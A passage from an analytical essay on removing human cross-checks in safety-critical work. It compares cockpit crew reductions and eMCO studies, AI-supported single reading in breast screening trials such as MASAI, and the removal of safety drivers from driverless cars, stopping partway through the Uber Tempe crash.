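| Fully qualified first officers | Require an airline transport pilot certificate and a rating on the aircraft type | Compulsory from 2013 |

The FAA's written guidance cites the 1981 task force in its background section, but the agency issued it in 1993, too late to inform its decisions to certify the 757, the 767 and the 747-400 for two pilots. Evaluators had gained a good deal of experience by then, which may have made the guidance better. But a manufacturer or union that disagreed with a decision in the 1980s had no such document to hold the agency to.

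CRM also spread unevenly while it remained voluntary. The NTSB asked the FAA in January 1990 to make it compulsory. The FAA responded with an optional training scheme in 1991 and guidance in 1993, so the NTSB asked again in 1994. The NTSB cited a small survey by the pilots' union in which three of eight airlines gave newly promoted first officers no realistic simulator flights with a full crew. More than half of the first officers in the 37 accidents it studied had been in the job less than a year.

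The delay over first officers' qualifications is the most surprising. In a two-person cockpit the first officer is the only cross-check on the captain and the only backup, so that person's competence matters more than it did when there was also an engineer. Raising the required qualification needed no new technology, but Congress acted only after a commuter airliner crashed near Buffalo in 2009. The FAA's rule took effect 32 years after the task force recommended it.

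### The missing measurement

Automatic systems took over most of the flight engineer's work on fuel, electrics and pressurisation, and Roscoe's results suggest that two pilots could handle what was left. TCAS eventually became better at detecting nearby aircraft than a person in the third seat, because it works in cloud and covers every direction. When a pilot suddenly fell ill on a domestic flight, the other pilot had always been enough.

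The spare person was harder to replace. When both pilots are busy, nobody is free to go into the cabin, as someone did on Qantas 32, or to talk to the ground while they fly. Long flights, but not short ones, have regained some of this spare capacity through relief pilots, who are aboard to cover rest breaks but can help if they are awake and in the cockpit. An engineer also had separate training and his own view of the aircraft's systems, so he might have caught mistakes that two pilots with the same training would both make.

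IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' unions, still argues that a third crew member takes on enough of the work for the other two to consider the whole situation and anticipate problems. This is plausible despite the excellent safety record of two-person cockpits, because a safe system can become slightly less safe in one respect while improving in many others.

To settle the question, researchers would need to know the share of errors that two pilots miss and a third person catches. They could have estimated it from the 1960s to the 1990s, when airlines flew similar aircraft with two-person and three-person crews. Passenger airlines have since retired nearly all their aircraft with flight engineers, so researchers would now have to use a simulator.

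## The proposal to remove the second pilot

Two proposals would leave only one pilot at work on an airliner for part or all of a flight. Under extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), two pilots would handle take-off and landing together, but one would fly alone during cruise while the other slept. Under single-pilot operations, the airliner would carry only one pilot.

Airlines now put a third pilot, and often a fourth, on long flights so that pilots can rest in turn while two stay at the controls. eMCO would let an airline fly some of these routes with only two pilots. Single-pilot operations would use one fewer pilot on every flight, but the aircraft would have to land itself if the only pilot collapsed.

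Airline pilots are already alone at the controls for short periods, while the other pilot goes to the toilet or naps in the seat. European guidance allows naps of up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully. An eMCO segment would be much longer, and European researchers tested a version lasting 150 minutes. Airlines would also count on these segments going ahead when deciding how many pilots to send.

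### Who wants smaller crews

Reuters reported in June 2021 that Airbus and the Hong Kong airline Cathay Pacific were working on a way to fly the A350 with one pilot during cruise. In 2022 more than 40 states, most of them European, asked ICAO to begin work on standards for extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) and single-pilot flying. Supporters expect these changes to lower costs and ease a shortage of pilots. They also argue that automation already does most of the work in cruise.

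In April 2018, the US House of Representatives passed an aviation bill that would have required the FAA to set up a research programme, with NASA's advice, on cargo aircraft flown by one pilot with help from computers and a remote pilot. ALPA campaigned against the provision, and Congress left it out of the final law that October. The provision would have paid for research without authorising any flights, so dropping it removed a possible source of evidence about single-pilot flying.

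The pilots' groups ALPA, IFALPA and the European Cockpit Association united in 2023 to oppose both proposals. They argue that a second pilot catches errors, shares the work in an emergency and can take over from a sick colleague. As in 1981, both sides have money at stake.

### NASA's simulator comparison

NASA and the FAA had already compared crew sizes in a study described in *An Assessment of Reduced Crew and Single Pilot Operations in Commercial Transport Aircraft Operations* (Bailey et al., 2017). Thirty-six airline pilots flew a full-motion Boeing 737-800 simulator in normal conditions and with system failures. Some flights had both pilots on duty, some had one pilot resting when the trouble began, and others had one pilot flying alone throughout. The researchers compared different groups of pilots, so individual skill could account for part of any difference in results.

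Pilots flying alone had a significantly higher workload than two-pilot crews, and they rated both safety and their own performance significantly lower. Yet the pilots overcame every failure in all three arrangements.

The 737 had its ordinary equipment, so the experiment tested removing a pilot without adding anything to compensate. If a crew only has to be sufficient, as the FAA required of the DC-9-80, a lone pilot who copes with every failure is some evidence that one pilot is enough. But the higher workload and lower safety ratings count against flying with one pilot if it must be as safe as flying with two. A few dozen pilots were also far too few to reveal a rare disaster.

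### The European study

After manufacturers approached the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) about both ideas, it commissioned a study led by the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Zon and Roelen (2025) examined the events a crew might face in cruise, from a change of altitude to a fire, and considered what would be different if one pilot were asleep. They drew on published research, interviews, a survey of European pilots and two simulator experiments. The standard was an equivalent level of safety, meaning that eMCO had to be as safe as flying with two pilots on duty.

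*Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) lists Airbus, Dassault, Embraer, the airlines' association IATA and the pilots' unions as members of the study's consultation group. The subject was so sensitive that EASA asked the researchers to stop promoting their website and kept them out of public conferences. The 1981 task force, by contrast, held its hearings in public.

The manufacturers said that eMCO aircraft would have new systems to monitor the pilot and support the crew, but they gave the researchers few details. Zon and Roelen therefore wrote repeatedly that they could not estimate how well such systems would work.

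### Incapacitation

*Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024) estimates how often a pilot suddenly and completely loses the ability to fly. It uses the general population's death rate from heart and circulatory disease as a low estimate and the rate of hospital admissions for those diseases as a high one, then adjusts both because pilots are healthier than average.

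| Pilot's age | Estimated sudden, complete incapacitations per million flight hours |
|---|---|
| 25–44 | 0.001 to 0.06 |
| 45–54 | 0.01 to 0.5 |
| 55–64 | 0.06 to 1.0 |

If 365 airliners each flew three 150-minute eMCO segments a day, they would accumulate a million hours of solo flying in a year. If the pilots were aged 55 to 64, one might suddenly collapse every year, or only about every 17 years. Even the lower rate is too high to ignore if nobody notices the collapse. ALPA's *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025) concludes that authorities could not certify pilots over 60 for eMCO.

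Partial incapacitation appears to be much more common. Pilots in the survey noticed "subtle" incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, according to *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025). The survey did not define the term, and the answers probably include ordinary tiredness. Pilots who opposed smaller crews may also have been more willing to respond. But even a hundredth of that rate would be about 20 times the highest estimate for sudden, complete collapse.

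On a normal flight, pilots rely on each other to notice if one of them becomes incapacitated. In a 1971 experiment with simulated subtle incapacitation, the other pilot took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice, and 90 seconds on average. Zon and Roelen wanted any replacement for the second pilot to detect incapacitation about as well.

Roelen and colleagues found no single instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation. Eye trackers can detect drowsiness, but sunglasses and changing light interfere with them. Wristbands measure heart rate less accurately when the wearer moves. Boeing already offers a monitor that displays a message if the pilots have not touched certain controls for a set time, but a healthy pilot in cruise may have no reason to touch anything. European privacy law and pilots' objections could also rule out medical sensors.

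False alarms are another problem because real collapses are so rare. Suppose a monitor never misses a collapse but gives one false alarm every 1,000 hours. At one collapse per million hours, it would wake the resting pilot unnecessarily about 1,000 times for each real emergency, and crews would soon learn to distrust it.

A flight attendant could check on the pilot every 15 minutes instead. But the attendant would arrive, on average, seven and a half minutes after a sudden collapse, and might not recognise that the pilot was confused. Cargo flights usually have no cabin crew.

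### Fatigue and waking up

*Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia" and Task 6* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) describes an experiment with five crews in an Airbus A320 simulator in Germany. The pilots arrived at 3 a.m. after about three and a half hours' sleep. From 6:30, the captain flew alone while the first officer slept in the other seat, wearing sensors that recorded brain activity.

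Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several thought they had briefly nodded off. Some avoided moving or calling the cabin because they were afraid of waking their colleague. But the researchers had also forbidden coffee and food, and no crew flew the same route with both pilots awake, so tiredness from the early start may explain much of the result.

Sleep inertia is the grogginess and poor thinking that follow waking, and it can last up to 35 minutes. To test its effect, the researchers interrupted three crews' eMCO segments with news that their destination had closed, then set off an engine fire about three minutes later. The other two crews completed the segment and faced the same fire about 40 minutes later.

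| Average time from fire warning | Interrupted rest (3 crews) | Completed rest (2 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Press the fire button | 1.0 minute | 0.9 minutes |
| Release the first extinguisher | 1.2 minutes | 1.0 minute |
| Clear the warning | 6.1 minutes | 2.3 minutes |

The crews with a newly woken pilot performed the urgent actions almost as quickly. Most of the difference in the last row comes from one crew that took 11 minutes to clear the warning, a step that was not urgent. But one of the three woken pilots judged himself unfit to help, so the captain did both jobs and checked his own work.

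These results are mildly encouraging about simple, practised tasks. They provide little evidence about harder decisions, which sleep inertia probably affects more than it affects speed. The sensors recorded sleep in only two of the woken pilots, and both woke from light sleep. The researchers wanted ten crews to fly both versions, but they recruited only five in ten months, and each crew flew once.

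A sudden loss of cabin pressure would leave much less time. Zon and Roelen noted that a person at 35,000 feet may have only 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The resting pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask in that time. Aircraft can begin an emergency descent automatically, which would help, but the resting pilot would still need the mask.

### Cross-checks and workload

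*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the second experiment, in which nine crews each faced two emergencies in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. In one, a passenger's illness worsened, improved and then became a heart attack. In the other, two hydraulic systems failed one after the other. The first officer flew alone while the captain waited in a briefing room or coffee bar. The captain was supposed to stay out of decisions for 15 minutes after the wake-up call.

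In eight of the 18 runs, the first officer chose a diversion airport before the captain was back on duty, and the crew later changed four of those choices. In the clearest case, a first officer headed for Lisbon without noticing that the weather had closed the airport. He found the mistake himself while explaining his decision to the captain. Having to explain a decision to a second pilot can therefore be enough to expose an error.

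Other changes are harder to count as corrections, because two pilots working together may have made a good choice worse. Three crews in the hydraulic emergency calculated their landing distance without reverse thrust, although it still worked, and this ruled out every nearby airport. The researchers could not establish whether the crews left it out deliberately. Two of the four changed decisions sent the aircraft to London, about an hour farther away, despite a warning to land as soon as possible.

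The experiment shows that lone pilots can make mistakes with nobody there to notice. One first officer accidentally switched off the autopilot just after the first hydraulic failure, then switched it back on when a warning alerted him. The experiment had no runs with both pilots on duty from the start, so it can't show how many more mistakes lone pilots make than two-pilot crews.

Workload depended heavily on the emergency. On a scale from 0 to 10, the typical lone pilot rated mental demand at 3 in the medical case and 7.9 in the hydraulic one, which two pilots rated 10. Several said the same failure would have been much harder on an older Airbus with less automation. These ratings understate what a pilot would face alone, because in 11 of the 18 runs the captain began helping before the 15 minutes were up. Those captains had not been asleep, so they had little reason to wait, but other pilots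 also thought a fixed waiting time was unrealistic in an emergency.

The pilot on duty must also decide when to wake the other. In the medical emergency, four first officers called the captain after the first or second report from the cabin, while five waited until a diversion was unavoidable. Calling early tended to keep the workload down. But on a real flight, a first officer may be reluctant to wake a captain for something that might turn out to be minor.

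Longer duty limits would increase that reluctance. If regulators let eMCO crews work longer because they can sleep on board, an interrupted rest could leave a crew without enough permitted time to reach its destination. Zon and Roelen assumed that the limits would stay the same, which removes the main commercial reason for eMCO, so they expected it to bring costs but no economic benefit. To assess the version that airlines would want to buy, a study would need to include longer duty limits and the pressure they create.

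### Toilet breaks and security

The pilot on duty would have to stay strapped in for the whole segment because of turbulence. Healthy pilots average a little more than two hours between toilet breaks, less than the 150-minute segments tested. A pilot who could not wait would have to wake the other pilot and might need to leave before that pilot was fully alert. Shorter segments would help but would give the resting pilot less sleep. Airbus has listed a safe toilet break among its aims for eMCO but has not publicly explained how it would work.

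If the resting pilot sleeps outside the cockpit, a violent passenger could block the way back. With single-pilot flying, someone could also jam or hack the radio link to a pilot on the ground. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck also pointed out that giving each flight its own ground pilot would save nothing, while sharing one among several flights would leave the ground pilot bored for long periods and then suddenly very busy. They concluded that the aircraft would need to be able to fly and land on its own.

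Regulators have already certified some small jets for one pilot, including the Cessna Citation 525 and the Pilatus PC-24. This shows that one person can handle a fast aircraft, but regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft, which carry far fewer people than airliners.

### Germanwings 9525

The cockpit door also protects a pilot who intends harm. On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings flight 9525, an Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit. The copilot locked him out and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. About ten minutes later the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. French investigators concluded that the copilot had acted deliberately.

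Three days after the crash, EASA advised airlines to keep at least two people in the cockpit at all times. When a pilot left, a flight attendant would come in. An attendant can't fly the aircraft but could have opened the door for the captain. In 2016 EASA relaxed the advice and let airlines decide after assessing their own risks. German airlines dropped the practice the following year. They argued that the practice kept the door open for longer and gave more people access to the cockpit.

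eMCO would turn a few minutes alone into several hours on each flight. The danger of a deliberate crash would probably not rise in proportion, because a pilot who has decided to crash needs only one opportunity and a toilet break already provides it. Still, a scheduled period alone would be easier to plan around, and a sleeping colleague would be slower to notice the descent and return.

Medical monitoring would do little to stop such a pilot, who may be awake and physically well. Medical examinations are also a weak barrier. Roelen and colleagues reported that examiners miss at least half of pilots' mental health problems because pilots hide them for fear of losing their licences. Software that detected an absurd command, such as a descent into mountains, could help more. But if the software could overrule the pilot, its designers would have to make sure it never overruled a pilot who was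 right.

### What the researchers concluded

Zon and Roelen concluded that nobody could currently show that eMCO was as safe as normal two-pilot flying. The main unsolved problems were detecting incapacitation, replacing cross-checks and dealing with sleep inertia. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck found that single-pilot operations faced several of the same problems and some harder ones.

They did not find that eMCO would cause a particular number of accidents, or that it could never be safe enough. Neither simulator experiment included a pilot collapsing or tested the systems that manufacturers were developing. AFM's headline, *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns*, therefore makes the result sound more final than it was.

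### Equivalence as the standard

In 1981 the burden of proof had in effect fallen on the unions. The European study instead placed it on supporters of the smaller crew, who had to show that something would replace each contribution of the second pilot, including the cross-checks that the FAA's criteria had left out.

This also changed which side commercial secrecy hurt. It had hampered the unions in the DC-9-80 dispute, but in the European study manufacturers weakened their own case by withholding details, because the researchers gave no credit for systems they could not assess. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to disclose more next time.

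Supporters can object that such a standard may block real improvements. The manufacturers proposed to keep safety equivalent overall, with new equipment making up for the missing pilot. Zon and Roelen judged each situation separately. Suppose that, over a very large number of flights, eMCO added five accidents because a pilot was alone in cruise but prevented eight because pilots were better rested for landing. It would be safer overall but would still fail a test that required equivalent safety in every situation.

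This is a fair criticism of the method, but supporters would still have to show that the offsetting benefit exists. There is little evidence on rest. Only two first officers completed their rest in the A320 simulator. Afterwards, one reported less fatigue than the captain and the other reported the same level. Relief pilots already let crews sleep on the longest flights, so eMCO may not improve rest there.

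Equipment that would also help two pilots should not count in eMCO's favor. An automatic emergency descent or a better warning system works whether the other pilot is asleep or awake. To isolate the effect of removing a pilot, researchers would have to compare the same new aircraft with one pilot on duty and with two.

A second objection is that airlines can't collect evidence from eMCO flights until regulators permit them. But researchers could answer many of the questions in simulators first. Suppose two-pilot crews choose a poor diversion airport in 10% of simulated emergencies, and regulators would accept any rate below 20% for eMCO. If the two arrangements were equally good, researchers would need about 140 runs with each, far more than the 18 in Munich, to have an 80% chance of showing that eMCO met the limit. That would be expensive but feasible for a manufacturer. Airlines could also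 study the naps that pilots already take in their seats, during which one pilot flies alone.

The European standard had no set margin, so an opponent can always ask for more evidence. The 90-second benchmark for noticing a sick pilot came closest to a measurable target, but it was based on one experiment from 1971.

### Where the proposals stand

EASA suspended its research on eMCO and single-pilot operations in June 2025 (Dharma, 2025, *EASA suspends research on single-pilot operations*). The agency turned to "smart cockpit" technology, such as health monitoring and tools for managing workload, which might one day support new ways of operating. The European Cockpit Association said the single-pilot idea had stalled for the time being, according to the magazine FLYER.

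Development continued elsewhere. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes work up to August 2025 on automated assistance for smaller crews and on systems that could take over from an incapacitated single pilot. Cargo flights may again be the first to use smaller crews. An advocate of two-pilot crews told the magazine Aerospace America that a freighter lost over the ocean would kill only its pilot. Starting with freighters would reduce the deaths in an accident but would not make an accident less likely, and freighters also have to fly over land to reach their airports.

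In late 2026, airlines still have to keep two pilots on large passenger jets in Europe, and none flies eMCO. ICAO's standards also require that required flight crew stay at their stations in cruise, except for operational duties or physical needs such as a toilet break. To allow eMCO, ICAO would have to amend that standard, or individual states would have to declare that they depart from it. Meanwhile, manufacturers could fit the new monitors in cockpits that still have two pilots awake and count how often the monitors detect a problem the pilots missed, and the reverse.

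## Replacing the second reader in breast screening with AI

In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). The second reading is a cross-check, much like those in a cockpit. Since 2021, some hospitals have used AI to drop that reading for most women. Unlike the removal of the flight engineer, this change was tested in a randomised trial, by Swedish researchers.

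### Why two radiologists read each mammogram

The evidence review for the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) pooled studies of single and double reading. Two readers found about 497 cancers per 100,000 mammograms, compared with 460 for one. They also left fewer interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. There were 172 per 100,000 with two readers and 220 with one. The studies are old and mostly used X-ray film, but they suggest that removing the second reader without a replacement would increase interval cancers by about 28%.

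Double reading takes a lot of radiologists' time, and many countries are short of radiologists. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* reports that the Danish Health Authority responded to such shortages by recommending that AI replace the first reader if studies showed that it worked.

AI can also sort the scans by giving each mammogram a score for how likely it is to show cancer. Most cancers are in the small group with the highest scores, so a programme can send that group to two radiologists and the rest to one.

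### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) enrolled 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. After each woman's mammogram, a computer randomly assigned her to AI-supported reading or to standard double reading without AI.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes how software called Transpara scored the AI group's scans from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. On scans that scored 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists looked at the marks only after reading the scan without them. Radiologists always made the final decision on whether to recall a woman for more tests. The same 16 radiologists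 read for both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's scans to read.

Among the first 80,000 women, 92% of the AI group's scans went to just one radiologist each. The 7% of scans that the AI scored 10 contained 208 of the 244 cancers found in that group. In the 30,464 scans it scored 1 to 7, radiologists found only six cancers, about one for every 5,000 scans.

The researchers could have stopped the trial at that point if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. This limit was loose, because they expected double reading to find 5 per 1,000, so the trial could have continued with the AI group missing nearly 40% of those cancers. The AI group's actual rate was 6.1 per 1,000.

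*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results for all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers after two years of follow-up. The counts of false alarms and interval cancers in this table are calculated from the papers' published totals and rates.

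| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, and its radiologists found 29% more cancers with almost the same rate of false alarms.

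### Why interval cancers matter most

The number of cancers found at screening can rise even if a programme has lost a useful check. Suppose the software helps radiologists find 20 extra tumours that would never have caused harm, but they miss 10 dangerous ones that a second reader would have caught. The programme finds 10 more cancers than before, but its patients are worse off. The 10 dangerous tumours keep growing, and some turn up as interval cancers, which generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening.

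MASAI's designers therefore made interval cancers the main outcome. They decided in advance to accept at most 20% more interval cancers with AI, weighing the extra cancers against the reading time saved. At the control group's rate, a 20% increase would have meant about one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women. This non-inferiority margin was fairly strict, because the older studies suggest that removing the second reader without using AI would have exceeded it.

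The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The upper end of the interval was just inside the margin, so the trial passed. If both groups had had the same number of interval cancers, an interval of the same width would have reached about 35% more, and the trial would have failed. Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, reported that AI reduced interval cancers by 12%, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

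Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group than in the control group, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Many of the other extra cancers were probably slow-growing tumours that the next screening would have found, and some might never have caused harm. The AI group had 68 in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, against 45 in the control group. About half of the extra in situ cancers were high-grade, so they can't all be assumed harmless. The next round of screening should show how many of the extra cancers radiologists simply found earlier.

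### What the second reader would still have added

The MASAI trial showed that one reader with software was not much worse than two readers without it. Software that helps one radiologist would probably help two as well, just as a better warning system helps two pilots, but the trial did not measure how much a second reader would have added when the software was in use.

Dembrower and colleagues (2023) came closer to measuring this in ScreenTrustCAD, a study of 55,581 women in Stockholm. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that two radiologists and an AI system read every scan, and that the radiologists did not see the AI's results. The two radiologists found 250 cancers, one radiologist and the AI found 261, and all three together found 269. Removing one radiologist from the three readers therefore meant finding eight fewer cancers, or about one for every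 7,000 women. No one ever obtained a comparable figure for removing the third crew member. The figure leaves out interval cancers, but a health service can use it to weigh the loss against some 55,000 readings saved.

The cross-check that MASAI removed may also have been relatively weak. In that part of Sweden, the second radiologist can see the first one's decision, and may look less carefully knowing that a colleague found nothing. MASAI's result might not hold in programmes where the two radiologists read independently.

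### Germany and Denmark

In Germany, two radiologists independently read each screening mammogram, and both continued to do so in PRAIM, the largest study of AI-supported screening when it appeared. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The study followed 461,818 women at 12 sites, and at least one of the two radiologists used the AI for 260,739 of them.

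Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI software. Some used it to read scans it had tagged as normal, but switched to another viewer with better tools for suspicious ones. This left the AI group with fewer cancers to find, so the researchers had to change their planned analysis. After adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so much of the reported benefit depends on the adjustment being right.

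The study is more useful for showing how people and software catch each other's mistakes. When a radiologist judged a scan normal but the software had rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted a second look, and these alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists found 20 cancers in scans that the software had tagged as normal.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal. Reading work would have fallen by 57%, and the detection rate would still have been 17% higher than without AI. But the calculation could not include interval cancers, which need two to three years of follow-up. Some of the authors were affiliated with Vara, which makes the software. Another author, Alexander Katalinic, said that PRAIM and MASAI justified dropping human double reading when programmes use AI, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *How's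 AI working in breast cancer screening in Europe*. PRAIM gives that view little support because it never removed a reader, while MASAI gives it some, but only for the scans that its software scored below 10.

The Capital Region of Denmark, which includes Copenhagen, adopted single reading for some scans before any trial had reported. *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Vejborg, 2026) describes how the programme first tested the software on past scans from 114,421 women. Replacing both readers with AI would have raised false alarms from 2,107 to 5,825. From November 2021, one radiologist read low-scoring scans and two read the rest.

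*Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* (Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues) compared the programme before and after the change. Radiologists did 33.5% fewer readings, recalls fell from 3.09% to 2.46% of women, and detected cancers rose from 0.70% to 0.82%. However, the typical gap between screenings had also lengthened by nearly five months. This gave tumours more time to grow and become visible, so some of the increase in detection probably had nothing to do with AI.

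The remaining radiologist was still useful. By the end of 2022, radiologists had found 14 cancers among 53,438 scans that the software rated low-risk. All 14 were new or had changed since the woman's previous mammogram. Like a navigator taking a star sight, the radiologists had their own source of information. They could compare the two mammograms, while the software analyzed only the latest one.

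In February 2026, more than four years after the change, Vejborg's slides still listed interval cancers as the next results to come. Denmark's early figures are encouraging, but the programme removed a check well before it could report interval cancers, the outcome most likely to reveal a loss.

Official advice is divided. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis*, as they stood in July 2026, suggested using AI to support two readers and advised against single reading with AI, but rated the evidence for both as very uncertain. The expert panel decided on these recommendations in July 2023, according to the Commission's *Working groups* page, before MASAI published any results. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence revolutionises mammography screening* reports that new Italian guidelines suggest letting AI decide whether a scan gets one reader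 or two, but not letting it replace the second reader altogether.

MASAI tested one AI product with one make of scanner, and one centre did all the reading. Larger trials could show whether the results hold elsewhere. England launched one in November 2026 that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

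### When the software is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when one's own unaided judgement would have been better. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions they were told came from an AI system. The researchers had written the suggestions and made 12 of them wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

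Those figures are alarming, but the experiment was artificial. Radiologists had to pick one of several categories, which is harder than deciding whether to recall a woman, and no patient depended on the answer. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which encouraged the radiologists to trust the rest.

MASAI's designers deliberately used this bias. They expected low scores to lead radiologists to recall fewer healthy women, and high scores to help them miss fewer cancers. But a low score may also make a radiologist less careful with a scan in which the software has missed a tumour, and both checks would then fail together.

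The trial's interval cancer count already includes any such harm that occurred during the trial, which is a strong reason to trust a trial over a laboratory experiment. But the trial covered only the first 20 months of use. Lång and colleagues warned that radiologists might come to rely too much on the software once studies had shown it to be safe. The software has also changed, from version 1.7.0 of Transpara in MASAI to version 2.1.0 in the Danish programme by February 2026.

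### Loss of skill

Radiologists who work with AI might also get worse at reading mammograms without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 but still did some examinations without it. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

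The difference is unlikely to be chance, but something other than AI may have caused it. The researchers compared two periods rather than randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI. Venet Osmani, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, noted that total colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built over at least 2,000 examinations, though doctors could lose the habit of searching carefully sooner. And in the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than without AI in the first period. This suggests that the patients or working conditions had changed.

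The study is a good reason to keep measuring how well doctors work without AI, but it does not establish that AI made them worse. In MASAI, a loss of skill could have made AI look better, because the same radiologists also read the control group's scans. There is no sign that this happened, since they found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women in the control group, about the programme's usual rate.

Radiologists may also lose practice because they read less. The European guidelines suggest that each should read at least 3,500 mammograms a year. A radiologist who now reads 5,000 would read about 2,800 after a 44% reduction. A programme could avoid this by having fewer radiologists read mammograms, but it would still need a way to train new readers. In MASAI, only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone, and double reading gives beginners a colleague to catch their mistakes.

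### How the evidence compares with the flight engineer's

| | Third crew member, 1981 task force | Second reader, MASAI |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Existing flights, mostly in different types of aircraft | Women assigned at random |
| Largest acceptable loss | Never set | 20% more interval cancers, set in advance |
| Failures counted | 74 crew-related accidents in ten years | 175 interval cancers among women screened over 20 months |
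| Largest increase compatible with the data | 37% per departure | 18% |
| Who ran the main test | The manufacturer and the FAA | Hospital and university researchers, with charitable and public funding |

The trial also set a point at which the researchers could stop if the new arrangement did badly.

Some of this difference reflects better judgement, but screening is also much easier to test. Interval cancers happened about 1,000 times as often per woman screened as crew-related accidents did per departure. A computer can randomly assign women to trial groups after their images are taken, whereas an airline would have to reorganise its crews. If a trial of single reading goes wrong, the harm builds gradually and researchers can stop the trial, while one airliner crash can kill hundreds of people.

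The second reader's job is also simpler than the flight engineer's. The flight engineer did several jobs, so no single measure could capture everything that airlines lost. The second reader is meant to catch cancers that a colleague missed and help settle doubtful cases. Cancer registries record a missed cancer whether or not anyone suspects that a second reader would have found it, whereas accident investigators had never considered crew size as a cause.

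Lång and colleagues plan to store MASAI's mammograms and run updated software on them, which would show whether a new version still gives high scores to the women who turned out to have cancer. This test would not show how radiologists respond to the new scores, so programmes would still need to count interval cancers after each major update.

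## Removing safety drivers from driverless cars

Companies that develop driverless cars have removed people from them in stages, on public roads. At first, a safety driver sits at the wheel while the software drives, and a second employee may sit alongside to record how the car performs. Later, the company leaves the front seats empty and relies on remote staff, who can look through a car's cameras and send it guidance. One remote employee may watch several cars at once, or staff may connect only when a car signals for help or detects a collision.

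Unlike a safety driver, a remote helper who waits for a request does not monitor the car, so the software has to detect when it needs help.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

Uber's self-driving division tested modified Volvos in Tempe, Arizona, with two operators in each car. The operator at the wheel watched the road and the software, while a "co-pilot" in the passenger seat noted unusual events on a laptop. The co-pilot also called out road signs, helped with navigation and talked to the base, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*.

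In September and October 2017, Uber combined the two jobs. It said that a new tablet had made the notes simple enough for the driver to enter, and that one operator per car let it run more cars. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the consequences.

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and with each switch it ignored her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing.

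The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking by one second. Uber had built in this delay to avoid hard braking for false alarms and to give the operator time to take over. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other, which left the operator as the last safeguard.

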